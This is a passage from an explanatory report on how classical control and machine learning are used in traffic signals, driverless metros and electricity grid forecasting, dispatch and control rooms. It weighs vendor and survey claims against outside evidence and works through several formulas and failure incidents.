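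These levels don't show how autonomous the AI is or whether it is in use. A native model may only rank alarms for an operator, while a hybrid one could in principle send commands. A utility can also buy a native product and leave the AI features switched off.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Energy Management Systems (EMS) AI/ML Software Landscape* (2026), a table dated 4 March, lists products and what their vendors claim about them. Laboratory staff used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help choose the products and to extract claims from vendors' websites. They then checked that the links worked, compared the claims with available documents and had their own experts review the results. For a statement on a vendor's website, a working link and a matching document establish only that the vendor made it. The laboratory warns that marketing may overstate capabilities and says it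 has not tested the claims. The table has columns for key customers, accuracy and false alarms, which are good things to ask a vendor about, but a claim copied into them is still vendor-reported, even though a national laboratory published the table.

The same laboratory's guide for utilities, *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), can be misread in a similar way. It sorts possible AI uses by the consequences of failure and by readiness, from "Ready Now" to "Future State". The "Ready Now" label describes the technology and doesn't show how many utilities have installed it.

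### Surveys and unreported models

Operators can be wrong about whether their tools use ML. In interviews that NERC reported in November 2024, some users did not know that a tool used ML, and others wrongly believed that one did. NERC also heard that some marketing overstated the use of ML.

When few organisations use ML, mistaken yes and no answers in a survey usually don't cancel out. If 100 of 1,000 utilities use ML in the control room but 20 of those don't realise it, 80 correctly answer yes. If one in ten of the other 900 mistakenly answers yes, that adds another 90. The survey then reports 17 per cent instead of 10, and more than half of the yes answers are wrong.

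Self-selection can distort a survey more, even when everyone answers correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 utilities use ML, and 60 per cent of them reply because the subject interests them, but only 20 per cent of the others do. That gives 60 users among 240 replies, so the survey would find that 25 per cent of utilities use ML, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because users would still be more likely to reply.

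A survey's sponsor can inflate the reported adoption rate further without inventing data, by surveying its own customers or by combining "using, piloting or exploring AI" into a single answer. The difference between a pilot and lasting use may be very large. Jones and colleagues cite cross-industry data in which only 5 per cent of pilot projects delivered lasting value. That figure isn't specific to utilities, but it is a good reason to count pilots separately.

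The opposite error, overlooking AI that is in use, gets less attention. Organisations may keep quiet about a model because its details would help an attacker or a fraudster. OMB lets agencies withhold entries when disclosure would conflict with the law, and it exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and AI in national security systems. It requires agencies to count AI inside larger products, but they can only report the AI they know about. NERC's interviews showed that users may not know that the software they bought contains a model.

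Models that have been in use for a long time are also easy to overlook. Lee (2026) interviewed two unnamed US utilities, one of which had used ML "for decades" in forecasting and analytics. Two utilities are a tiny sample, but the example is plausible. A vendor would want to publicise a model that ran a whole power station by itself, so a lack of publicity is some evidence that no such system exists. But there is little reason to announce a demand forecast that has fed the same scheduling software for twenty years, even though it is an automatic input that may affect which plants run the next day.

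## Traffic signals and driverless trains

Software has changed traffic signals for half a century without a person approving each change, and some metros have carried passengers without a driver since the 1980s. These are the oldest closed-loop systems that most people encounter every day, and nearly all of them use classical control. Machine learning came later. It mainly advises engineers and interprets camera images, and at a few junctions it chooses the signal timings.

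### Webster's formula

The signals at a junction repeat a cycle that gives each group of compatible movements, called a phase, a turn at green. Engineers choose the cycle length, the split of green time between phases, and the offset, which is the delay between a green at one junction and the matching green at the next. With a good offset, cars that leave one junction together reach the next as its light turns green.

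The usual starting point for the cycle length is Webster's formula, which many design manuals adopt with only minor changes, according to the University of Idaho:

$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}.$$

$C$ is the cycle length, in seconds, that minimises delay. $L$ is the time lost in each cycle, usually the total of the gaps between one phase's green and the next. $Y$ measures how busy the junction is. For each phase, an engineer divides the traffic arriving in its busiest lane by the traffic that lane could carry if its light were always green. $Y$ is the sum of the results for all phases.

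Suppose the main road's ratio is 0.40, the side street's is 0.30 and the junction loses 10 seconds per cycle. Then $Y$ = 0.70 and the best cycle is 20 ÷ 0.30, or 67 seconds. Of the 57 seconds left for green, the main road gets about 33 and the side street 24. If rush hour adds about a fifth more traffic, raising $Y$ to 0.85, the best cycle doubles to 20 ÷ 0.15, or 133 seconds.

A timer stuck on the 67-second plan would give green for 57 of every 67 seconds, or 85 per cent of the time. Rush-hour traffic needs exactly that much, so a chance bunch of cars leaves a queue that later cycles can't clear. Engineers can store a second plan for rush hour, but stored plans become less effective as traffic patterns change. DETR's *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a leaflet from what was then Britain's transport department, puts the loss at about 3 per cent a year and gives an estimate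 that updating all of Toronto's plans would take 30 person-years.

### SCOOT and SCATS

SCOOT, which Britain's Transport Research Laboratory developed, replaces the stored plans with timings it recalculates continuously. Its detectors, usually wire loops under the road, sit at the upstream end of each approach, so the software registers cars before they reach the stop line. It builds a profile of arrivals over the signal cycle, predicts delays and stops, and works out whether a small change in timing would reduce them. Three separate optimisers make the changes.

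| Timing | How often SCOOT reconsiders it | Size of one change |
|---|---|---|
| Split | At every change of stage | 1 to 4 seconds |
| Offset | Once per cycle | 4 seconds |
| Cycle | Every 5 minutes, or 2.5 when cycle times are rising rapidly | 4, 8 or 16 seconds |

The cycle optimiser identifies the critical junction in a region and adjusts the cycle time to keep that junction at 90 per cent of capacity. Lengthening the cycle from 67 seconds to 133 takes at least five changes, so ten minutes or more. These small steps let SCOOT follow traffic without the disruption that earlier systems caused by switching between whole plans, and they limit the damage from one bad reading.

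SCATS, developed in New South Wales in the 1970s, has detectors at the stop line that measure how fully traffic uses each green. TransCore (2021), a supplier, says it measures every lane in every cycle. SCATS reacts to the traffic it has just served, whereas SCOOT predicts the traffic about to arrive. According to Roads and Maritime Services' *Traffic Signals in Microsimulation Modelling* (2018), SCATS divides control between two levels. Regional computers set the cycle, splits and offsets. The controller at each junction can extend a phase, end it early or skip it, and any unused time goes to the main road. Neighbouring groups of junctions can join ("marriage") to share a cycle length and separate again ("divorce") when traffic changes.

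DETR, which helped pay for SCOOT's development and so wasn't a neutral judge, estimated that SCOOT cuts delay by about 12 per cent compared with up-to-date fixed plans and 20 per cent compared with typical ones. In a Toronto trial, SCOOT cut delay by 14 per cent on average and by 61 per cent after a baseball game, when traffic was very different from what the stored plan assumed. Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation* credits SCATS with 21 per cent shorter travel times and 40 per cent fewer stops but doesn't name the studies behind these figures.

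Neither system needs machine learning. Engineers wrote the traffic model and the objective, and they calibrate SCOOT's model by comparing it with traffic on the street. Later versions of SCOOT use stored traffic data when a detector breaks, which is closer to looking up an average than to learning.

The central computer doesn't have full control of the lights either. Under Transport for NSW's *Traffic Signal Operation* (2024), the roadside controller has its own settings for the minimum green, the yellow, and the all-red period that lets cars clear the junction. SCATS sets how long a green runs beyond its minimum. If the connection fails, the controller switches to stored plans for the time of day and uses a clock to stay synchronised with neighbouring controllers.

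### Machine learning at the junction

Google's Green Light is advisory. Its software infers a junction's current timing from phone movements and suggests improvements to the city's engineers, who accept or reject each one. A typical suggestion moves five seconds from one phase to another. Google (2025) counted 18 participating cities.

Boston has published the most detail. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former chief of streets, writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that engineers have applied the AI's recommendations at more than a quarter of the city's 900 signalised junctions. Delay at the modified junctions fell by 13 per cent on average, but the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they didn't help or made things worse. The AI sometimes misreads the phases at complicated junctions. It also ignores some trade-offs that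 engineers care about, such as when a longer cycle near a train station would speed up cars but keep pedestrians waiting.

The evidence for this use is operator-reported, with some outside measurement. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gives a similar figure of 13.5 per cent, from when 114 junctions had been changed, and says that the traffic data company INRIX worked with the city on the evaluation. The average may still overstate the software's effect. If 13 per cent describes only the changes that Boston kept, the average over all the changes it tried would be nearer 9 per cent. Any review of the old timings would also have produced some of the gain, since several of the problems Green Light found were broken detectors or wrongly configured plans. Google Research's *Green Light* advertises "up to 30%" fewer stops, but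 that is a best case from early data.

Reinforcement learning can go further and choose the timings itself. A program tries out timings, usually in a simulator, gets a score that falls as waiting times rise, and gradually favours the choices that score well. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 per cent less delay in simulation than a fixed timer and 34.4 per cent less than a controller that adjusts its greens to detected vehicles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) used an optimised version of that second kind of controller for comparison and found smaller reductions, of 11 to 32 per cent, also in simulation. It warns that several challenges remain before the method is ready for use on real roads.

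Field trials suggest a smaller advantage than simulations do. VivaCity, a British company, worked at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years and then ran a pilot in Cambridge. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme, VivaCity's system managed vehicle congestion in the pilot as well as MOVA, the classical controller already in place, and brought benefits for walking and cycling. VivaCity says an outside evaluator compared the system with a recently validated version of MOVA. That may explain much of the difference from the simulations, where the rival controller is often weaker and the drivers behave as programmed. The earlier Manchester trials ended with a better result, a 23 per cent cut in journey times, but at a single junction in Salford.

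The Manchester work did include a closed loop. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the vendor's own account in Highways News, describes only one junction, which the vendor's software controlled from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. with nobody monitoring it, as part of a comparison with the existing system.

San Anselmo, a small town in California, has had an AI controller at its busiest junction since August 2025. The system tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second, and picks a signal timing plan from an allowed list, according to the US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). It is a closed loop bounded by that list. Machine learning may be used mostly for the tracking, because simulating each allowed plan and choosing the best is ordinary optimisation.

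The department reports about 30 per cent less time spent at the junction. The magazine Governing attributes a similar figure, for peak hours, to an initial analysis by the supplier, Roundabout Technologies. In KTVU's *One Bay Area town is improving traffic with AI*, the town's public works director guessed 25 per cent. He also put the saving at more than 90 hours a day across 65,000 vehicles, which works out to about five seconds per vehicle.

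A vision model can also supply data to an ordinary controller. The model counts cars or detects waiting pedestrians, and a classical program uses this automatic input to set the lights. VivaCity's sensors classify road users with 97 per cent accuracy, a figure that Transport for London independently validated, according to Connecting Cambridgeshire. An error usually just delays people. If the camera misses a pedestrian, she waits longer, but the controller still won't show green to two conflicting streams of traffic.

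In San Jose, LYT's software extends green lights or shortens red ones for approaching buses, and city officials report that buses run 20 per cent faster (Local News Matters, 2026). According to the city, the software operates in a closed loop within the signal controllers' limits. SCOOT has offered bus priority since 1996, so the function doesn't require ML, and the 20 per cent figure combines any benefit from the model with the effect of giving buses priority at all.

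The term AI is applied even more loosely to the signals on Highway 68 in California, nine of which switched to adaptive control in May 2026. The county transport agency describes the system as AI (TAMC, 2026), but it adjusts continuously to traffic, as SCOOT also does. Early results reported in Monterey County Now show that average speed in the busy direction rose from 19.5 to 21.6 miles per hour in the morning, which shortens the trip by about 10 per cent. In the afternoon the gain was under 3 per cent, and traffic on the side streets waited longer.

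### Trains without drivers

A metro is easier to automate than a street because other traffic doesn't pull out in front of the trains. The international standard for urban rail, IEC 62290, classifies lines by how much of the staff's work the equipment does.

| Grade of automation | Who runs the train | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, with equipment that brakes if the train goes too fast or too far | Many conventional metros |
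| 2 | Software drives between stations; a driver in the cab handles departures and emergencies | London's Victoria line, since 1968 |
| 3 | No driver in the cab; an attendant on board can take over | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | No staff needed on board | Paris Métro line 14, since 1998 |

The grades of automation measure how little a train depends on staff, and a grade 4 line may contain no machine learning model. Even at grade 1, software can brake the train without the driver's approval.

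Many newer metros use communications-based train control (CBTC). Each train works out its position and reports it by radio. A computer beside the track then sends back a movement authority, the point beyond which the train may not go, usually a safe distance behind the train in front. As that train moves on, the authority moves with it. The computer on board keeps the speed $v$ low enough that

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\,t_r + m \le d,$$

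where $b$ is the braking rate the train can count on, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes act, $m$ a safety margin and $d$ the distance to the end of the authority. Take a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, a delay of 2 seconds and a margin of 50 metres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) the train needs 200 + 40 + 50 = 290 metres. With only 150 metres available, it has to slow to about 12 metres per second. If the reports from the train ahead stop, the authority stops advancing and the train behind brakes before reaching its end.

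An interlocking has final control over train routes where tracks meet or cross. When a dispatcher requests a route from platform 1 to the main line, for example, the interlocking allows it only if the track is clear, the points (the movable rails) are locked in the right position, and no conflicting route is in use. The same conditions apply whether the request comes from a person, a timetable program or a neural network.

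None of this needs ML. The equipment can directly measure the few relevant facts, such as a train's position or whether the points are locked, and the laws of braking are well known. Engineers can also check the interlocking's rules against every combination of routes.

Dispatching leaves more room for machine learning. When a train runs late, a dispatcher has to decide which train goes first at the next junction, and a poor choice may delay a dozen others. Deutsche Bahn has introduced an AI assistant that suggests such decisions to dispatchers on some of its suburban S-Bahn networks, including Stuttgart's. The assistant is advisory, and the reports of its deployment and of reduced delays come from Deutsche Bahn itself. Methods can be compared more openly in Flatland, a competition in simulated dispatching backed by the Swiss, German and French railways. In its 2020 round, classical planning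 methods beat the reinforcement-learning entries.

### Failures and fail-safe design

A fail-safe system is designed to go into a state that can't hurt anyone when a part breaks. The track circuit, an old way to detect trains, works this way. A weak current runs through the rails and holds a relay closed. When a train's wheels short-circuit the rails, the relay opens and the signal behind the train turns red. A broken wire or a dead battery also opens the relay, so the system treats the fault as a train and stops traffic even though the track may be empty.

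The design depends on faults being treated as danger, but in Washington in June 2009, faulty electronics in a track circuit produced a stray signal that mimicked an empty track. The control system stopped detecting a stationary Metro train and commanded the one behind it, which was driving automatically, to run at full speed. Nine people died in the collision. The physical failure was limited to those two trains, but the Metro went back to manual driving for most of the next fifteen years.

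Singapore has had both a safe and an unsafe failure. In 2016, trains on its driverless Circle Line kept braking for no apparent reason. Investigators found that faulty equipment on one train was disrupting the radio signals of the trains it passed, which stopped because they had lost contact. The fault disrupted the line for weeks but caused no collisions. A year later, on a different line with new CBTC equipment, a failure removed a software safeguard around a train at Joo Koon station, and the train behind ran into it, injuring more than thirty people.

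A backup computer also failed in Hong Kong in 2019, during a night-time test of new signalling. When it took over control, it lacked the data on a conflict at a crossover near Central station, and two trains without passengers collided. The software in all these cases was classical, and an ordinary programming mistake was enough to defeat the protection.

Road signals usually fail more gently. When the central traffic computer of Montgomery County, Maryland, broke down in November 2009, about 750 signals lost their rush-hour timings but kept working from their local controllers. The county had two days of severe traffic jams. How far such a failure spreads depends partly on how many junctions share a computer. One SCATS regional computer can run up to 250 junctions, so losing it would leave those junctions on stored plans while the other regions carried on.

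A power cut bypasses this protection. When much of San Francisco lost electricity in December 2025, many signals went dark. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but as a safeguard they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. According to the company, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars left waiting added to the congestion.

Fail-safe design turns dangerous failures into delays, but those delays can still spread. On a metro with a train every two minutes, a ten-minute stop holds up five trains behind it. An AI dispatcher whose requests pass through a working interlocking could jam a whole network with bad requests, but it couldn't send two trains onto the same piece of track.

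The method works because a stopped train is safe and the city can manage without it for a while. A power grid can't stop in that way. In Spain in 2025, each disconnection protected a generator, as braking protects a train, but worsened the overvoltage for the generators still connected.

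## Electricity forecasting and dispatch

Grid operators have to plan how much each power plant will produce before they know how much electricity customers will use, so they rely on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Some of these forecasts come from neural networks, a type of machine learning model, and some go automatically into the software that dispatches power plants.

### From forecast to instruction

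ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, receives a forecast for every wind and solar farm for each of the next 168 hours. *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* (Mago, 2021) also describes a system-wide forecast that covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. Expected demand minus expected wind and solar output gives the net load, which other plants and batteries have to supply.

The hourly forecasts feed unit commitment, the decision about which plants to switch on. A large coal or gas plant may need many hours to start, so it may not be available at the peak unless someone commits it the day before. In Texas, plant owners make most of these decisions. ERCOT then runs an optimiser to check whether the running plants can cover the forecast plus reserves, and it can order more to start.

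Economic dispatch divides the load among the plants that are running. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_g \sum_i c_i g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i g_i = D, \quad g_i^{\min} \le g_i \le g_i^{\max}, \quad |F_\ell(g)| \le F_\ell^{\max},$$

where $g_i$ is the output of plant $i$, $c_i$ its cost per megawatt-hour, $D$ the load to meet, and $F_\ell(g)$ the flow that results on line $\ell$. Engineers call the dispatch security-constrained when the flows must also stay within limits after the sudden loss of a line or plant. ERCOT's version runs every five minutes.

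Suppose customers are about to use 1,000 MW. A cheap plant can produce up to 900 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and an expensive one charges $60. The forecast is 970 MW, so the optimiser sets the plants to 900 and 70. (If the line from the cheap plant could carry only 850 MW, the optimiser would choose 850 and 120, at an extra cost of $2,000 an hour.)

Production is now 30 MW too low, and the frequency starts to fall. After the governors' first response, automatic generation control raises output by 30 MW from regulation reserve, which is capacity that the operator pays some plants to keep free. At its next run, the optimiser uses a better load estimate and sets the expensive plant to 100 MW, which frees the reserve for the next error. Nobody approved the 970 MW forecast or had to notice that it was wrong. With only 20 MW of regulation, however, the frequency would stay low until the next run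 or an operator stepped in.

In Texas, the wind forecast directly changes $D$. ERCOT's dispatch used to assume that wind output would stay constant for the next five minutes. ERCOT's *Addition of Intra-Hour Wind Forecast to GTBD Calculation* (2017) proposed adding a predicted change, equal to the forecast ramp per minute multiplied by five and by an adjustable factor. If wind output is forecast to fall by 20 MW a minute and the factor is 1, the other plants' target rises by 100 MW before the wind drops. ERCOT adopted this for wind in 2018 and for solar in June 2021. Mago reports that the average error over the first three weeks of the solar version was 60 MW per five minutes, compared with 85 MW under the old assumption.

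Day-ahead forecast errors are far larger. *System Operations Update* (Woodfin, 2026) reports that ERCOT has met its goal of keeping the average error in its day-ahead net-load forecast under 4,000 MW. Later forecasts correct most of this error before dispatch, so regulation has to cover only the error from the last few minutes. A bad day-ahead forecast still does harm when it leaves too few plants running, because dispatch can't use a plant that hasn't started up.

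### Which forecasts are learned

New York's grid operator, NYISO, combines a neural network with linear regression to forecast demand in each of its eleven zones. ISO New England combines a neural network with a similar-day method, which starts from demand on comparable past days. A staff forecaster is responsible for the result and must produce the first version by 5:30 each morning, so the model's output goes through a person before it is used in later steps.

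Australia has used a learned model closer to the point of dispatch. Hagenbuchner and Tsoi (2016), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Models for Australian Energy Market Operators Five Minute*, examined the neural network that the national market operator used to forecast demand five minutes ahead. They worked at a university and wrote for the body that makes the market's rules, so the deployment is independently confirmed, at least for 2016. According to the slides *Forecasting demand in the national electricity market*, they found that the network's design was about 20 years old and that it performed poorly with volatile demand, sudden spikes and customers who respond to prices. Forecasts at five-minute intervals leave little time to review each one, so a learned model with known weaknesses had been an automatic input to a national grid well before the current interest in AI.

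Britain's system operator has worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that uses machine learning to forecast solar output from satellite images and weather data.

ERCOT's best-documented ML model predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold. According to ERCOT's 2025 white paper, the model averages the results of several learning algorithms, which ERCOT retrains daily on the previous 240 hours of data. Ten days of data will seldom include an ice storm, and ERCOT uses a separate deep-learning model for some extreme weather. The battery forecast is advisory, since operators have had it for general awareness since June 2025, according to Woodfin.

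A companion tool forecasts large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency miners that switch off when power is expensive. The white paper describes the tool as machine learning, but Woodfin describes the cryptocurrency model in use as statistical. Butler notes in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* that accurate price information improves these predictions. The problem is therefore partly circular, because the price depends on the dispatch, which depends on the load.

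It is less clear how much ML goes into the wind and solar forecasts that feed ERCOT's dispatch. Outside vendors produce them from inputs such as weather variables, site measurements and generic power curves. An engineering formula without ML could use all of these inputs, but commercial forecasters commonly add ML to correct the output of weather models. So the evidence for ML at ERCOT is strongest where the model only informs operators and weaker where its output would act automatically.

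Some published error figures come from Enverus, which sells competing forecasts and has a reason to choose days when its own did better. Enverus puts ERCOT's day-ahead load error on 19 June 2026 at 1.76 per cent and its own at 1.12 per cent. At a demand of 80,000 MW, an error of 1.76 per cent is about 1,400 MW.

| ERCOT forecast | Average error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, day ahead, 19 June 2026 | 1.76% | Enverus |
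| Wind, day ahead and hour ahead (charts to 2020) | 4.28% and 2.36% | Mago |
| Solar, day ahead and hour ahead (charts to 2020) | 5.84% and 4.80% | Mago |
| Battery charge, typical week | 6.23%, or 619 MWh | ERCOT |
| Large flexible loads, typical week | 6.62%, but 16.01% in the early evening | ERCOT |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some forecasters divide the error by installed capacity and others by actual output. Enverus reports that the grid operator's wind forecast for one trading hub in California was off by an average of 892 MW in June and July 2025, or 18 per cent of capacity, while Enverus's own forecast was off by 606 MW.

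*AI for the Grid*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey suggesting that only 23 per cent of grid operators use AI in daily operations such as load forecasting. CSIS concludes that AI tools in electricity "remain at the pilot stage". That conclusion is too broad for forecasting, where operators have routinely used neural networks for years and may overlook them when answering a survey.

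### How operators can override the chain

ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units and runs its dispatch 288 times a day, so no operator could approve each instruction. Operators can change the forecasts the dispatch uses or correct its instructions.

Operators at ERCOT's Reliability Risk Desk, which monitors wind and solar power, can choose between two wind forecasts. The desk's manual (ERCOT, 2025) says they should consider switching if the current forecast has been more than 2,000 MW too high for at least three hours, or more than 3,000 MW too high for at least one, and the other has been more accurate. The manual advises against "chasing the forecast" for small gains. An engineer can also override the wind forecast manually, for instance when ice stops the turbines. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025) tells operators to review and select the next day's demand forecast,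 and to call the forecasting group if the available forecasts differ widely and they can't tell which is right.

The software also automatically sets the predicted ramp to zero if wind output moves in the opposite direction for more than 25 minutes, or solar output for more than 35 minutes. This fallback does not catch a forecast that gets only the size of the ramp wrong, such as a predicted drop of 50 MW when the real drop is 300 MW.

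ERCOT's Real Time Desk manual (2025) tells operators to make sure the dispatch software's solution is reasonable. They can add a manual offset to the total, run the optimiser again, or set emergency output targets for the plants if the optimiser fails.

Operators are most likely to use these powers when something goes visibly wrong, such as a fall in frequency. Other errors can last much longer. In ERCOT's real-time market, wrong input data for the dispatch software caused most of the price anomalies, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. Such an error may send the wrong price to every plant in an area while supply and demand stay in balance.

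### Line ratings and learned power-flow solvers

The line limits in the dispatch problem are estimates too. A wire heats up as it carries current, and as it heats it expands and sags. Its rating is the steady current at which it reaches its highest safe temperature, roughly

$$I_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q_{\text{air}} + q_{\text{rad}} - q_{\text{sun}}}{R}}.$$

Here $q_{\text{air}}$ and $q_{\text{rad}}$ are the heat that each metre of wire loses to the air and by radiation, $q_{\text{sun}}$ is the heat it gains from the sun, and $R$ is its resistance per metre. If a breeze doubles the net cooling, the rating rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Utilities have traditionally set ratings by assuming hot weather and little wind. A dynamic line rating uses actual or forecast conditions instead, so the optimiser can often send more cheap power down the same line.

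Dynamic ratings are in service on some lines, including those of the Belgian grid operator Elia and the Pennsylvania utility PPL, which use sensors on the lines. This approach doesn't need ML, because the rating can be calculated from the sensor measurements with the heat equation. Newer products use learned weather models to estimate the wind at each span, without a sensor on every line. CSIS recommends demonstration projects for AI-assisted ratings, which suggests that routine use is still limited. Setting a rating too high is more dangerous than setting it too low, because an overloaded line can sag into a tree, while an underused one wastes cheap power.

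Learned approximations of optimal power flow are further from use. Optimal power flow is the dispatch problem with a fuller model of the network, and it can be slow to calculate when operators want to test many possible failures, so ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time. ERCOT lists machine learning as a potential way to speed up the work. Most published tests of these approximations use simulated networks.

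The risk of such a model would depend on what engineers let it decide. A neural network can produce a complete dispatch in milliseconds, but the outputs might add up to 998 MW when the load is 1,000 MW, or slightly overload a line. Alternatively, the network can estimate a good starting point for a classical solver, which then finishes the calculation and checks every limit. A bad estimate would slow the solver but wouldn't produce an unsafe instruction. The second design is somewhat slower, but the added safety seems worth it in a control room.

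### Batteries and virtual power plants

Closed-loop software is already common in battery trading. Programs such as Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic forecast prices, plan when to charge and submit bids to the market. The price forecast may come from ML, while the planning can be ordinary optimisation. This is a bounded closed loop, because the market operator decides which bids to accept in dispatch and the battery's own controls keep it within its physical limits. Most of the evidence comes from vendors, who have little reason to disclose how much of the decision depends on a learned model.

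A small change in a price forecast can reverse the decision to charge a battery. Suppose a battery returns 85 per cent of the energy it takes in, and power costs $40 per megawatt-hour now. Each megawatt-hour it later sells costs 40 ÷ 0.85, or about $47. The software charges the battery if the forecast price is $50, but leaves it idle if the forecast is $45. Owners with similar forecasts may therefore all charge, or all wait, at the same time.

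In an April update, Woodfin (2026) reports that Texas's battery fleet fell from about 88 per cent charge to 21 per cent during the evening peak of 27 January. Cold weather, weak wind and expensive gas kept electricity prices high overnight, and the batteries had recharged to only 44 per cent by 5 a.m. Between 5 and 6 a.m., operators at ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered six thermal units online, with a combined capacity of 1,189 MW, to reduce the dependence on batteries. The batteries discharged through the morning at up to 4,822 MW and were down to 10 per cent by about 8:10. ERCOT found that 27 of them were too empty to follow its instructions.

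This could have happened without any model malfunctioning, because each owner had a good reason not to buy expensive power at night, even though the grid would need full batteries at dawn. Woodfin doesn't report how many of the batteries used automated bidding, so the episode isn't evidence against automated bidding. ERCOT's proposed remedy, which is still in development, is also classical: an optimiser that plans battery charge over many hours. When staff ran a prototype on that day's data, it identified the problem and recommended starting more plants early so that the batteries could charge.

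In a virtual power plant, software operates thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats as if they were one plant. Commercial schemes run in Australia, Britain and the United States. Utilities have switched water heaters and air conditioners off by radio for decades, although CSIS claims that only recent advances in AI make coordination on this scale possible. ML is more useful for predicting what the devices can contribute, such as how many cars will be plugged in at six o'clock. Customers can usually override the software, which limits the harm in any one home but makes the devices' total contribution harder to predict.

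### When forecasts fail together

Many competing forecast vendors start from the same few weather models, chiefly those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the US National Weather Service. If one of these models predicts a cold front's arrival six hours too late, the demand, wind and solar forecasts that depend on it may all be wrong at once. ERCOT's *Load Forecast* describes a backcast, which separates weather error from other forecast error. Staff rerun the demand model with the weather that actually occurred, and any remaining error comes from the demand model itself.

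A second vendor helps less with a shared weather error than with a broken data feed. Enverus published the average day-ahead errors of its own and ERCOT's wind forecasts for four days in October 2025:

| Day | ERCOT's forecast | Enverus's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 2,139 MW | 1,761 MW |
| 28 October | 3,408 MW | 2,280 MW |
| 29 October | 3,739 MW | 2,485 MW |
| 30 October | 1,401 MW | 863 MW |

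Both forecasts had their largest errors on the 29th and their smallest on the 30th, and the other two days rank in the same order. A vendor chose these four days, and some days are harder for every forecaster, so the pattern doesn't prove that the two forecasts share a weather model. But it does illustrate the operator's problem, because on the 29th switching to the better forecast would have cut the error by a third and still left about 2,500 MW.

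Moderate forecast errors can also add up to a large one. For the peak hours of 10 September 2026, ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rated the potential error as low for demand and medium for wind and solar, but high (more than 4,000 MW) for net load. Dynamic line ratings could add to the problem, because a forecast with too much wind may overstate both the output of wind farms and the cooling of the lines that carry their power.

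The same arithmetic applies to neighbouring grids. If $n$ operators each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the typical error of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

If ten operators each have a forecast error of 100 MW, the total error is 316 MW if the errors are independent, 742 MW if their correlation is 0.5, and 1,000 MW if they are perfectly correlated. The more correlated the errors are, the less operators can cover shortfalls by buying spare power from each other, because they tend to be short at the same time.

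This happened in the eastern United States during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, when PJM, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and several other operators all underestimated demand. TVA and Duke Energy had to impose rolling blackouts. The main cause was that the cold disabled a very large number of power plants, but the forecast errors also made it harder for operators to prepare and to help their neighbours. Extreme cold just before Christmas is rare, so any model fitted to past demand, whether a neural network or a simple regression, had few similar days to learn from.

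Texas had a related problem during the freeze of February 2021. Mago explains that ERCOT's vendors used outages reported by wind-farm owners to improve their estimates of how much wind power would be lost to ice. Ice had already stopped some turbines by then.

Learned weather models could make shared errors more or less common. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in 2025 alongside its physics-based model, and comparing the two can reveal mistakes. But several of the leading learned models were trained on the same historical dataset, ERA5, so products from different companies may have the same gaps.

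Grid operators hold reserves to cover these errors, and they size them partly from past forecasts. Mago (2023), in *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*, explains that ERCOT sets its 10-minute and 30-minute reserves from historical net-load forecast errors, then adjusts for new wind and solar farms and adds more for riskier hours. If ML improves forecasts on ordinary days but not in rare storms, the historical errors will appear to justify smaller reserves, even though the storms will require as much as before.

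## Electricity control rooms

Outside forecasting, few tools in electricity control rooms use machine learning. Most machine learning tools for other tasks are prototypes or trials that advise operators. Utilities let software switch equipment on local power networks without human approval, but that software mostly follows rules that engineers wrote.

### What operators do

On a quiet shift, an operator compares flows, voltages, frequency and reserves with their limits and makes small corrections, such as switching in a capacitor to raise the voltage. Much of the other work is planned. Before a crew can repair a line, operators work through a switching order, a written sequence of breakers and switches to open, close, lock or earth. A step taken out of order can black out customers or leave the crew next to a live wire.

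An emergency usually starts when equipment trips unexpectedly. The operator has to work out what tripped, check what would happen if something else failed, and bring overloaded lines back within their limits in the time allowed. That may mean changing generators' output, switching lines or, as a last resort, cutting off customers. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that operators often face several such tasks at once, which have different deadlines and must be done in the right order. Their tools are poorly connected, so they read each output separately and draw their own conclusions. They also typically judge risk without software. Some high-impact tasks, presumably including restarting a grid after a total blackout, are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career.

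Control room software could be much better, but operators are demanding about new tools. Cassiadoro and colleagues list conditions for accepting one, including accuracy, round-the-clock availability and a way to take manual control when it malfunctions. A model that works well only on ordinary days would be a poor fit, because operators need the most help on unusual days.

### Alarms, contingencies and early warnings

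A single fault can set off alarms from relays, breakers and voltage meters at several substations. Alarm triage means grouping and ranking these alarms so that the operator sees the tripped line before the alarms that resulted from it. Written rules can do much of this, but they work poorly for combinations of alarms that nobody anticipated.

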